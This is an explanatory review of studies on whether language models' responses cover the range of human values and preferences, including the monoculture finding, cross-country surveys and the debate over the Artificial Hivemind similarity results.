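# Do Language Models Offer Less Variety Than People Want? Model Responses, Human Moral Preferences and Preference Data

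## What is compared: model responses, human choices and candidate sets

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns in two broad stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. In post-training, its developers adjust it so that its answers are useful and suit the people who read them. Much of post-training relies on preference data, which developers collect by showing people several responses to the same prompt and recording which one each person prefers. Language models usually write those responses, so people can choose only among what the models wrote. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine whether models offer enough variety for this purpose, especially where people's values differ.

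### From a prompt to a trained model

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss" to show where preference data can go wrong. Some users would like a reply that affirms their faith ("May the love and support of your faith bring you strength"), while others would like a secular one ("Remember that healing takes time"). A developer who wants to serve both groups has to find out which users prefer which reply.

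The developer starts with a candidate set, meaning the responses to one prompt, usually two to four, among which an annotator will choose. The standard way to produce it is temperature sampling. At each step the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

and draws one token at random. The temperature $T$ sets how random the draw is. Near zero the model almost always takes the most probable token, at one it uses its learned probabilities unchanged, and above one unlikely tokens gain ground. To get four responses the developer runs the whole process four times, and no run influences another.

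If 5% of a model's replies to the grieving user mention faith, a set of four independently sampled replies has a $1 - 0.95^4$, or about 19%, chance of containing at least one that does. In roughly four sets out of five, then, the annotator sees no such reply. Raising the temperature may not help much, because two replies can differ in every sentence and both be secular.

The annotator now picks a response. If the set contains both kinds and she picks the religious one, the developer can store a preference pair, with the religious reply as chosen and a secular reply as rejected. If all four are secular, she still has to pick one, perhaps the warmest or the shortest. The record then shows only that she preferred one secular reply to another, so the developer can't tell her apart from someone who wanted a secular reply all along. Zhang and colleagues liken this to offering an apple or a banana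 to someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit.

A preference dataset consists of many such records, and developers can train on it in several ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate the chosen responses by making each of their tokens more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, using the model before this training as the baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, has the model write a group of new responses to a prompt, scores each, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The scores often come from a reward model, a separate model trained on preference pairs to predict what people would choose. These methods can learn from the contrast between religious and secular replies if the dataset pairs one with the other,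 but not if all its replies are secular.

### Two dimensions of value

Counting the values in a candidate set requires a list of values. Zhang and colleagues take theirs from Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, two political scientists who analysed the World Values Survey, a long-running series of national surveys. Its questions include how important God is in the respondent's life, whether abortion is ever justifiable and how proud the respondent is of their country. Inglehart and Welzel used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated answers, and found two such dimensions.

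One dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Traditional values emphasize religion, ties between parents and children, deference to authority and national pride. Secular-rational values place less weight on these and more on reason, individual autonomy and openness to social change. A traditional reply to the grieving user might be "Lean on your family and your church, and pray together." A secular-rational one might be "There is no set time for grief to end, and a counsellor can help you work through it."

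The other dimension runs from survival to self-expression values. Survival values put economic and physical security first and are associated with low trust and wariness of outsiders. Self-expression values include support for environmental protection, gender equality and a say in economic and political decisions, as well as tolerance of foreigners and of gay and transgender people. If a user cannot decide between two jobs, a reply reflecting survival values might be "Take the permanent post with the pension, because savings come first," while one reflecting self-expression values might be "Take the one where you have a voice in how things are run."

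Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that two axes leave out a great deal, but use them as a minimum requirement. A preference dataset that doesn't capture even these broad differences, which also track common political divides, is unlikely to capture finer ones.

### From opinion surveys to open-ended replies

Earlier researchers took a more direct route and gave the questionnaires to the models. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, assembled 1,498 questions that the Pew Research Center had put to its panels of Americans, and compared the model's distribution over the answer options with the public's. Their alignment score averages, over all questions $q$ in a set $Q$,

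$$1 - \frac{WD(D_{model}(q),\, D_{people}(q))}{N_q - 1}$$

where $N_q$ is the number of options and $WD$ is the Wasserstein distance: how much probability has to move, and over how many steps of the answer scale, to turn one distribution into the other. If people split evenly between the two ends of a four-point scale and the model puts everything on one end, half the probability has to move three steps, and the score is 0.5. The models that developers had trained with human feedback tended to voice only the dominant view of certain groups. One of them, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the comparison to other countries with Anthropic's Claude. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish did not bring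 the answers closer to those of people who speak these languages. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, later reached a different result on language. With 144 World Values Survey questions and a newer set of models, a switch to the questionnaire's own language improved alignment in over 82% of the cases they tried. They had also changed how they read off a model's opinion, asking it to state a percentage for each option instead of taking its next-token probabilities.

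*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined how much such answers depend on the way the question is asked. It used the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places respondents on a left-right and a libertarian-authoritarian axis. Most earlier work with the test had forced models to pick one of its options. When models were not forced to choose, they gave substantively different answers. Their answers also changed with how they were forced, with paraphrases of the statements, and again when they could reply at length, as they would to a real user. Researchers still use the test. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) concedes that fixed options miss much of an open-ended stance, but defends them as a consistent basis for comparison at large scale.

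It is also unclear how people's survey answers about God, work and government translate into a preference for one chatbot reply over another. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran their own study, in which 15,000 people in five countries chose among replies to everyday prompts.

### Three comparisons and their measures

Recent claims about how similar models are rely on three comparisons that are easy to confuse, and a result from one does not apply to the others.

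Zhang and colleagues compare human choices with model outputs. People choose among prepared replies that span a value dimension, models answer the same prompts freely, and a judge model (here OpenAI's GPT-4o) classifies each answer by the pole it leans towards. The measure for candidate sets is coverage, the share of sets that contain at least one response expressing a given value. If 12 sets out of 100 include a traditional reply, the coverage of traditional values is 12%, whether those sets hold one such reply or three. Coverage suits the purpose because one religious reply is enough to form a pair. But it depends on the size of the set. The model that mentions faith 5% of the time reaches 19% with four responses and 40% with ten, so figures are comparable only between sets of equal size.

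In a comparison of human judgements with model judgements nobody chooses between responses. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, gave models personal dilemmas from an online advice forum where people had already passed judgement. Both sides call the behaviour acceptable or unacceptable and give a reason, and the researchers extract the moral values that the reasons invoke. They measure the spread of those values by normalized Shannon entropy, which in its usual form is

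$$H = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i$$

Here $K$ is the number of values and $p_i$ the share of all mentions that goes to value $i$. The result is 0 when every mention goes to a single value and 1 when all values are equally common. With four values:

- Shares of 25%, 25%, 25% and 25% give $H = 1$.
- Shares of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5% give $H \approx 0.42$.

Such figures need careful interpretation because the human reasons come from many people, while the model's may all come from one model answering the same question repeatedly. A single person's reasons would also look narrow compared with those of many people.

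Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, compare texts with texts, and the texts all come from models. They drew 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and ran every response through an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two such lists $u$ and $v$ is

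$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.8. Fifty responses make 1,225 pairs, and the model's score for that prompt is the average similarity over these pairs.

Embedding similarity can misrepresent coverage in either direction. A religious and a secular reply to the grieving user are both a couple of gentle sentences about loss, so they may well have similar embeddings even though they are at opposite ends of a value dimension. Four secular replies, including a poem and a list of helplines, could look varied by the same measure and still not include one the religious user would choose.

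### What "algorithmic monoculture" has come to mean

The phrase "algorithmic monoculture" in the title of Zhang and colleagues' paper has its background in research on hiring. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defines it as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The metaphor comes from agriculture, where one pathogen can destroy a region that grows a single crop. The paper shows that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without a comparable shock.

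In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate on its own ranking. A firm can use its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that gives both firms an identical ranking. If the algorithm is exactly as accurate as a human evaluator, a firm whose rival uses it does better with its own evaluator, because an independent second look at the candidates is useful. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a point where that firm would do equally well with either. The rival's use of the algorithm still hurts the firm at that point, because a more accurate rival leaves weaker candidates behind. Just beyond that point, both firms have good reason to adopt the algorithm, and both end up with worse hires on average than if neither had. The proof assumes that an independent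 ranking is better for the firm than a shared one of equal accuracy, and that a less accurate competitor leaves better candidates.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) widened the definition of monoculture to cover similar systems that share components, such as training data. It also introduced the term outcome homogenization for cases where the same people receive bad outcomes from every decision-maker. Its measure is the observed rate of these cases divided by the rate expected if the decisions were unrelated. If two firms each reject half of all applicants, unrelated decisions would leave 25% rejected by both. If 40% are actually rejected by both, the ratio is 1.6. In the paper's experiments, sharing training data reliably raised homogenization, while sharing an underlying model had mixed effects that depended on how developers adapted it. The paper thus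 separated monoculture, which concerns how systems are built, from the homogenization of their outcomes, and treated the link between them as a hypothesis to test.

Zhang and colleagues combine the two. They use "algorithmic monoculture" broadly, for the situation in which many language models yield the same outcomes, and state that the term does not imply a common algorithm. Models from rival companies can therefore form a monoculture without sharing anything, so the term does not explain why they are alike. The harms found in hiring do not automatically follow either. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), who keep the strict sense in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, dispute some of those harms. They argue that when the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm leaves as many people without work as a variety of algorithms would. They give some weight to another objection, which is more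 relevant to preference data. A single algorithm tends to favour familiar options, and so explores less than a diverse collection of equally good algorithms.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the 21 models they tested form a monoculture in the loose sense, and that candidate sets drawn from such models keep many human preferences out of the data. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) criticize the text comparison by Jiang and colleagues. They argue that the published evidence does not establish such sameness, because any two answers to the same prompt would show much of the measured similarity.

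## The case that models offer less variety than people choose

While Jiang and colleagues compared models only with one another, Zhang and colleagues start with what people want. They argue that people who use chatbots for ordinary purposes want replies that reflect different values, and that models by default supply mostly one kind, whichever company made them. They released the paper in July 2025, revised it in February 2026, and published it at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations.

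### Choosing the values and the prompts

Before the main survey, the team ran an exploratory round on Remesh, a platform where participants write their own answers and vote on other people's. About 200 people took part in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The team had used earlier research to pick four value dimensions that seemed relevant to chatbots. These were the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, views on gender roles and family, and individualism versus collectivism.

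Participants judged ready-made replies to ten prompts and could describe a better reply if none suited them. For four more prompts, they wrote the reply they wanted. The team then coded these texts by the values they reflected, so it could find values outside the original four. The two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions separated people most clearly, so the team devoted 42 of the 60 prompts (70%) in the main survey to them.

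Most of the 60 prompts sound harmless. They include "Who were the Normans?", "Help me talk to my mom" and a request for a funny wedding toast to a groom the speaker used to date. The replies, each two or three sentences long, came from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, where most of the authors worked. For each prompt, the model wrote four replies with different perspectives on a value dimension. The team kept three of them, one for each pole of the dimension and one balanced, and added the model's default reply as the fourth option.

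When choosing a dimension for each prompt, the team favoured sets whose replies were clearly distinct and seemed equally plausible. The survey is therefore a good test of whether people disagree about the values in a reply, but a poor guide to how often they disagree in everyday use. The argument about preference data depends only on whether they disagree.

### What 15,000 people chose

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each country. The samples matched the national population on age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also on race. Each participant saw a random 20 of the 60 prompts and picked one of the four replies to each. Professional translators put the material into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. In India half the participants read it in Hindi and half in English.

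On the first dimension, the team scored a secular-rational reply as 1, a balanced reply as 0.5 and a traditional reply as 0. On the second, they scored self-expression as 1 and survival as 0. A person's score on each dimension is the average score of the replies they chose. The main analysis excludes all cases where someone picked the default reply, which happened 35% to 61% of the time, depending on the country.

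Suppose that a participant makes four usable choices on the first dimension and picks one traditional reply, two balanced ones and one secular-rational one. Her score is

$$\frac{0 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1}{4} = 0.5$$

Someone who picked the balanced reply every time would also score 0.5, so a middling score can come from either a preference for balance or choices that vary with the prompt. Scores based on so few choices are also noisy.

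Zhang and colleagues found that scores in all five countries form a single peak around the middle, not two opposed camps. But the scores vary widely. With the two dimensions as axes, a substantial share of people in every country falls clearly within each of the four quadrants. For example, some people prefer traditional replies that stress security, while others prefer traditional replies that lean toward self-expression.

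### What 21 models wrote

The team gave the same prompts to 21 open and commercial models and let them answer freely. Each model answered every prompt 20 times at a temperature of one, so its replies could vary.

GPT-4o then compared each reply with the balanced reply that the human participants had seen. Given the prompt, both replies and a description of the value dimension, it decided which reply was, for example, more secular-rational. Because judge models can favour whichever text comes first, the team ran every comparison in both orders. When the two verdicts conflicted, the team used the one to which GPT-4o had assigned the higher probability, and counted equal probabilities as a tie. A reply scored 1 if it was more secular-rational than the balanced one, 0 if it was more traditional and 0.5 for a tie. Averaging the scores over all prompts gave one point on the map, and the 20 rounds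 gave each model 20 points.

On the hand-labelled replies from the human survey the judge was right 80 to 84% of the time for the first dimension and 88 to 91% for the second, depending on the language. An error rate near 20% sounds high, but random errors would work against the finding. If a share $s$ of a model's replies is really more secular-rational than the balanced reply, and the judge is right with probability $a$ either way, the expected score is

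$$a s + (1-a)(1-s)$$

With $s = 0.9$ and $a = 0.8$, this comes to 0.74. Random mistakes pull scores towards the middle, so they can't produce a cluster away from it. A judge that systematically mislabelled neutral replies as secular could produce such a cluster, and the accuracy figures alone don't rule that out.

In English, the points for models from Meta, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and Alibaba fell almost entirely in the quadrant that is both secular-rational and self-expressive. A developer who mixes replies from these companies' models will therefore often get a candidate set with no traditional or survival reply, just as with a single model.

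### Where the 41% comes from

Zhang and colleagues sum up the mismatch in one figure: the models' English replies align with only 41% of human preference scores. To get it, they took the lowest score that the models reached on each axis and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. With $x_i$ and $y_i$ as person $i$'s two scores, $n$ as the number of people, and $x_{min}$ and $y_{min}$ as the models' lowest scores, the figure is

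$$\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\, i : x_i \ge x_{min} \ \text{and}\ y_i \ge y_{min} \,\}$$

Suppose the lowest model scores were 0.45 and 0.50. A person at (0.6, 0.55) would count as aligned, but a person at (0.9, 0.4) would not, despite a high secular-rational score, because the second score is below 0.50.

The method favors the models in two ways. A person who is more secular and more self-expressive than every model still counts as aligned, and a single unusually traditional point from one model moves the boundary for all of them. But the method is strict in counting someone who narrowly misses the boundary the same as someone at the opposite corner. Requiring people to clear both boundaries also lowers the share who count as aligned. If the two scores were unrelated and 64% of people cleared each boundary, 41% would clear both ($0.64 \times 0.64 \approx 0.41$), about 46% would miss only one, and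 13% would miss both.

The figure means that 59% of people have a preference score below the models' whole range on at least one of the two dimensions, not that 59% dislike what models write. It is still a strong result for an argument about preference data, because the models seldom write unprompted the kind of response these people typically choose.

### Other languages

Most preference datasets are almost entirely in English, the language in which the models' responses cluster most tightly. In French, Italian and Portuguese, the responses spread out more but stay mainly in the same quadrant. In Hindi, some models' responses shift towards traditional and survival values.

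Zhang and colleagues illustrate the shift with responses from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to a request for an introduction to a paper on the importance of Wikipedia. The English text focuses on civic engagement, accessibility and inclusivity. The Hindi text stresses that free information removes economic barriers, that Wikipedia is neutral and accurate, and that it saves time. The judge had to classify subtle differences of this kind.

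GPT-4o, the judge, was about as accurate on the Hindi test replies as on the English ones, so a general inability to read Hindi probably does not explain the shift. But those test replies were professional translations, and a small model's own Hindi may be harder to classify. If the shift is real, the monoculture is partly specific to English output, and the same models can express other values without being asked to. The team suggests that developers could use this by generating replies in one language and translating them into another, but has not tried it.

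### Countries and the people in them

On everyday chatbot prompts, people differed widely within each country, but the five countries' distributions looked much alike. This is surprising because the dimensions come from the Inglehart-Welzel map, whose axes were chosen because they distinguish countries. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) explains that the map rests on national-level indicators and that each point on it represents a whole country.

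Total variance in a score $X$ splits into the average variance within countries $C$ and the variance between the countries' averages:

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(X \mid C)] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[X \mid C])$$

In an invented example, two equally large countries have average scores of 0.48 and 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each. The variance within the countries is 0.04 and the variance between them is 0.0004, so nationality accounts for about 1% of the total. When most of the variation is within countries, as it is here, treating the country as the unit of moral diversity misses most of that diversity. A developer who built one model for each country, tuned to the national average, would give nearly everyone the same kind of reply. This would not serve an Indian user who wants a secular answer or a French user who wants a religious one.

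Zhang and colleagues suspect that the countries look alike because the prompts were about everyday, non-political topics. National histories shape answers to the World Values Survey's questions on religion and patriotism, but few countries have a settled view on everyday topics such as productivity hacks. Noise may also contribute, since careless choices increase the variance within countries but not between them.

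Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, reach a more mixed result for Europe. They used the European Social Survey, with 50,116 respondents in 30 countries, and put the same questions to ten models, among them OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. For every respondent and every model they computed how close the two sets of answers were. On a single question with $R$ answer options the score is

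$$1 - \frac{|a_{person} - a_{model}|}{R}$$

so a person who answers 2 on a five-point scale where the model answers 4 gets 0.6. They then tried to predict each person's average score, first from country of residence alone and then from 15 social variables such as education, income and religion.

Country alone explained about as much of the variance as all 15 social variables together, or more. Its share ranged from 7.3% for Mistral Large to 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, with the other models between 15% and 22%. The average scores of Sweden and Bulgaria, at the two ends of the ranking, differed more than those of any two groups on a single social variable. The countries' social make-up did not account for the differences, because the gaps barely shrank when Wightman and colleagues reweighted the samples to give every country roughly the same mix of people.

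How far this contradicts the five-country study depends heavily on the questions. The full set covers same-sex adoption, European unification, climate change and trust in institutions, and the answers may reflect a country's politics and media as much as personal values. A subset of 21 questions comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. Each describes a fictional person and asks respondents how similar they are to that person. On this subset, country explained much less for most of the models, and less relative to the social variables. Claude Opus 4.6 was a clear exception. The pattern fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation, since everyday chatbot prompts are even further from national politics. It can't confirm that explanation, because Wightman and colleagues measured how close people are to a model, not how much people differ from one another.

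Social scientists disagree about how much values depend on nationality. Wightman and colleagues cite Fischer and Schwartz, who argued in 2011 that values vary far more within countries than between them, and Akaliyski and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that nations are powerful cultural units. Even with country and all 15 social variables combined, the best predictions explained between 28% and 43% of the variation in closeness to a model. A developer who recruits annotators by nationality and demographic quota can therefore reach more kinds of people, but still has to ask each one what they prefer.

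In the European results, respondents with more education and higher incomes were closer on average to the models' shared position, and so were less religious respondents. Wightman and colleagues link the religious difference to questions on gender equality and homosexuality, which most models either refuse to answer or answer in favor of equal rights.

### Whether newer models differ

The 21 models in the five-country study date from 2024 and early 2025. The latest include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and developers have since replaced them several times. The studies below test newer models on related questions, but none had people choose among replies, so they provide no figure equivalent to the 41%.

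In June 2026, *The Economist* put questions from the World Values Survey to 25 frontier models. *More biases of AI models* (2026), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True that quotes the article, describes the questions as especially good at distinguishing people from each other. The magazine's chart puts most of the models in the familiar secular and self-expressive quadrant, though some are far apart within the cluster. Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek sit at opposite ends of the models' range on the traditional to secular-rational axis. These results have all the weaknesses that Röttger and colleagues found in questionnaires, but they suggest that the lean persists in models released since 2024, and that models with the same lean can still differ in degree. A model's national origin may matter less than one would expect, since *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) finds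 that American values persist in Chinese models.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) is closer in method because it used open-ended advice. It gave ten personal dilemmas to Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini in seven languages, and compared 840 responses with World Values Survey data from ten countries. All three models leaned more towards individualism than the survey respondents did. The gap was largest for Nigeria and reversed only for Japan. Claude and GPT-5.4 leaned by almost exactly the same amount, and Gemini somewhat less. The lean was stronger in dilemmas about marriage and gender roles but reversed in those about authority at work.

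When the dilemma was written in the country's own language, Claude's advice became more collectivist, Gemini's became more individualist and GPT-5.4's did not change. Only some of the older models shifted in Hindi. Developers therefore cannot rely on translation to add variety in every model, even if it does in a particular one.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) used a psychological scale to compare models with human profiles on Schwartz's values. Most frontier models came closest to the same human type, which puts stimulation, power and self-direction first. But their distance from the human consensus varied widely, at 15% above the human baseline for Claude Opus 4.6 and 186% above it for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The term "monoculture" therefore fits the direction of the models' deviation better than its size.

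In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight models, including some of the newest, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, an 18-item questionnaire on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. They compared the results with those of 5,171 adults. As a group, the models scored below the human average on all four scales and differed less from one another than people do. Individual models still stood out, and Claude Opus 5 came close to the human average on three of the scales. Lopez-Sola and colleagues point out that the models are not independent draws because they share training data and methods. Their narrow spread is therefore weaker evidence than a narrow spread among eight unrelated people would be.

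The same team compared an older model, Llama 3.1 70B, before and after post-training. Before post-training, its scores fell within the human range on three scales and just below it on the fourth. Afterwards, it scored significantly lower on those three, close to the scores of the eight newer models. Meta's post-training of the model included a reward model trained on human preferences, but one model and one questionnaire cannot establish that this caused the change. The questionnaire also measured beliefs about the world, which are not the same as the values expressed in a reply.

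## The case that the sameness of models is overstated

Jiang and colleagues argue that different models often answer alike, even when a prompt has many good answers. They call this the Artificial Hivemind. They warn that a developer whose model writes four near-identical replies may add little variety by taking each reply from a different company's model. In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined the evidence, partly using responses that Jiang's team had shared with them.

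### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang and colleagues took their prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between real users and ChatGPT. They kept short, non-toxic English prompts and used GPT-4o to separate those with one specific answer from those with many valid ones. The 26,070 open-ended prompts make up a dataset called Infinity-Chat, which includes "Name one meaning of life" and a request for a 30-word essay on global warming. Of these prompts, 58% ask for creative content, while only 2.3% are value-laden questions, 2.5% are controversial questions and 4.1% are requests for personal advice. A prompt can belong to several categories.

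To check that the prompts were open-ended, the team showed 100 of them to 86 people, with three people judging each. For 89 of the 100, a majority of the three agreed that the prompt was open-ended. In about a third of the individual judgements, people thought a prompt allowed more than 20 reasonable answers.

Across the more than 70 models the team tested, a model's responses to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8 on 70% of prompts. The share was 79% for the 25 larger or stronger models in the main analysis. Very small models repeated themselves much less. The 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2 exceeded 0.8 on 70% of prompts, but the half-billion-parameter version did so on only 20%. The team did not study quality, so some of the small model's variety may just be incoherence.

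Responses from different models were less similar than responses from the same model, but still very similar. Responses from a late-2024 version of GPT-4o had an average similarity of 0.88 with one another, 0.81 with those from DeepSeek-V3 and 0.75 with those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Rewording the prompts without changing their meaning reduced similarity only slightly. In a test with 30 prompts and 42 models, average similarity was 0.82 for responses to the same wording and 0.78 for responses to different wordings. Responses were also only slightly more varied on prompts that at least one person thought had more than 20 reasonable answers, with an average similarity of 0.80, compared with 0.84 on the rest.

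### How people rated the responses

Infinity-Chat also contains 31,250 human judgements, 25 for each of 1,250 items. Some are ratings of a single response and others are preferences between two responses to the same prompt. People often disagreed, and on some pairs the 25 judgements were spread almost evenly over all the options. Jiang and colleagues measured disagreement about a pair by

$$1 - \frac{\max(C_1, C_2) + 0.5\,C_{tie}}{C_{total}}$$

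where $C_1$ and $C_2$ count the people who preferred each response and $C_{tie}$ those who saw no difference. If 11 people prefer the first response, 9 prefer the second and 5 call it a tie, the result is 0.46. If all 25 prefer the same one, it is 0.

The team compared the human judgements with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four judge models. The scores followed the human averages less closely when people disagreed or rated the responses about equally. The second result matters for post-training because if a reward model scores one of two responses much higher, training will push a model towards that response even though people like both about equally.

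However, part of this drop would occur with any imperfect score. Suppose a score is the true quality of a response plus unrelated noise, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between score and quality is then $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. Among responses of more similar quality, with a standard deviation of 0.5, it falls to $0.5/\sqrt{1.25}$, or about 0.45, although the score is as accurate as before. The lower correlations are therefore weak evidence that reward models have a special difficulty with equally good responses.

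All these people judged text written by models and wrote no answers of their own, so the data don't show whether answers from 50 people would have varied more than 50 responses from a model.

### How similar two different answers already are

A similarity of 0.8 means little without a reference distribution, or null, that shows how similar responses would be without any convergence. Jiang and colleagues used pairs of responses to different prompts as their null. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the calculation, such pairs had a median similarity of about 0.11, and only 0.05% passed 0.8. One such pair was a blurb for an invented religion and an answer about what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Two answers to the same prompt would be more alike than such pairs, whether people or models wrote them, because they share a topic.

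The critics propose a harder comparison, between answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. If the prompt asks for a metaphor about time, one response might describe a river and another a thief. The critics looked for such pairs in the original responses of 43 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They identified ideas by two methods. In the first, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 read 100 responses to each of 15 prompts and assigned each response one core idea. In the second, an algorithm grouped the responses to 50 prompts by their embeddings, and two responses from different groups counted as different ideas. The median similarity of different-idea pairs was 0.70 by the first method and 0.72 by the second.

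| Pairs of responses to the same prompt | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, as labelled by Claude Fable 5 | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, as grouped by embeddings | 61% | 32% |
| All pairs in the original study | 81% | 61% |

The last row comes from responses that the original team generated with min-p decoding, a sampling method meant to increase variety. Its default settings gave figures at least as high.

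The labels are a better guide than the groups to whether responses express different ideas. For 34 of the 50 prompts, the first grouping algorithm gave unusable results, and the critics switched to one that always makes five groups. If all the responses to a prompt express one idea, the five groups will be five ways of wording it, and pairs from different groups will wrongly count as different ideas. The median hardly changed when the critics varied the number of groups from three to eight, but that can't show that the groups correspond to ideas. The labels don't have this problem, though they cover fewer prompts.

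On either method, a gap remains. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the original same-prompt pairs pass 0.8 about two to three times as often as their different-idea pairs, and they call the remaining convergence real. Their figures even allow a rough estimate of its size. Let $f$ be the share of different-idea pairs above 0.8 and $s$ the share of all pairs that express the same idea. Even if every same-idea pair passed 0.8, a total of 61.2% would require

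$$s \ge \frac{0.612 - f}{1 - f}$$

This gives at least 52% with the labels and 43% with the groups. So if the critics' rates also hold for the original pairs, roughly half or more of those pairs express the same idea. This estimate is approximate because the two sets of figures come from different selections of models and prompts and different sampling settings.

The critique is stronger against using one threshold for every prompt. Among pairs of responses labeled as different ideas, the typical similarity ranged from 0.33 on one prompt to 0.81 on another. A request for a two-sentence birthday card for a 50-year-old colleague who loves a certain restaurant presumably leaves less room for variation than a request for a short story. Cosine similarity is also only a modest guide to whether two responses share an idea. A random same-idea pair has a higher similarity than a random different-idea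 pair about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The harder comparison also limits what one can conclude from similarity between models. The similarity of 0.75 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far above 0.11 but only slightly above the 0.70 to 0.72 typical of different ideas.

The new reference level may be too high, though, because the different-idea pairs also come from models. Models may share habits of phrasing and structure that make even their different ideas sound alike. The reference level would then already include some of the sameness it is supposed to help detect. The critics found that shared style adds almost nothing to the similarity of responses on different topics, but they accept that only human-written responses could show whether it adds something within a topic.

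Their other objection about reference levels concerns a count of models. For each prompt, Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 responses from 25 models, picked the 50 most similar to one another, and found that about eight different models had written them. If each model kept to its own kind of answer, the number would be one. If the models were interchangeable, the 50 would resemble a random draw, which would include

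$$25\left(1 - \binom{1200}{50}\Big/\binom{1250}{50}\right) \approx 21.9$$

models on average. Eight is closer to one than to 22. But the most similar responses are not a random draw, so 22 is a rough guide, and nobody has measured how many of 25 truly varied writers would appear in such a group.

### One river and a long tail

The main example in the original paper is the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time." Jiang and colleagues plotted the responses of 25 models on a flat map and reported "just two primary clusters", one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. They made the map with principal component analysis, keeping only the two directions in which the response embeddings varied most. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the analysis with 15 mostly newer models and 12 topics, the top two directions accounted for only 25 to 41% of the variation, so responses that look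 close on such a map can be far apart in the other directions.

The critics next ran three clustering algorithms on the embeddings and found between 4 and 41 clusters, depending on the algorithm and the topic. This range casts doubt on a firm count of two, but it is too wide to support any other number. When they took smaller samples of the original responses to match the size of their own data, two of the algorithms found only one to three clusters.

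Reading the responses directly is more informative. Claude Fable 5 read 750 responses from the 15 models and recorded what each one compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5%, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. These shares add up to more than 100% because some responses offered several metaphors. In the 2,150 original responses available to the critics, the river appeared in 90.2% and the weaving image in 3.3%. The responses have one dominant image and a long tail of rare ones.

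This correction makes the models look more uniform, if anything. Much of the tail comes from five models that often answered with a list of metaphors, and 26 of the 37 images appear only in such lists. Among the 617 responses that committed to a single metaphor, 85.1% chose the river. Schaeffer and colleagues express the spread as an effective number of images,

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

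where $p_i$ is the share of image $i$. Two equally common images would give 2, and the single-metaphor responses give 1.86.

The tail still matters in practice. If a developer draws four single-metaphor responses at random from this pool, the chance that all four use the river is $0.851^4$, or about 52%, so nearly half of such draws would include at least one other metaphor. If the models could produce only two metaphors, no number of draws would yield a third. For this reason the critics reject the original paper's conclusion that the remedy has to come from training, and they report that rewording the prompt already raises measured diversity.

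The topic of time also favoured the original claim. Among the critics' 12 topics, it had the most similar responses within each model, with an average similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.74 for food. When responses were labelled by their main idea, the most common idea accounted for 68% of the sampled responses about time and about 72% of those about change, but only 23% of those about nature. A single figure for the sameness of models would hide this threefold difference between topics.

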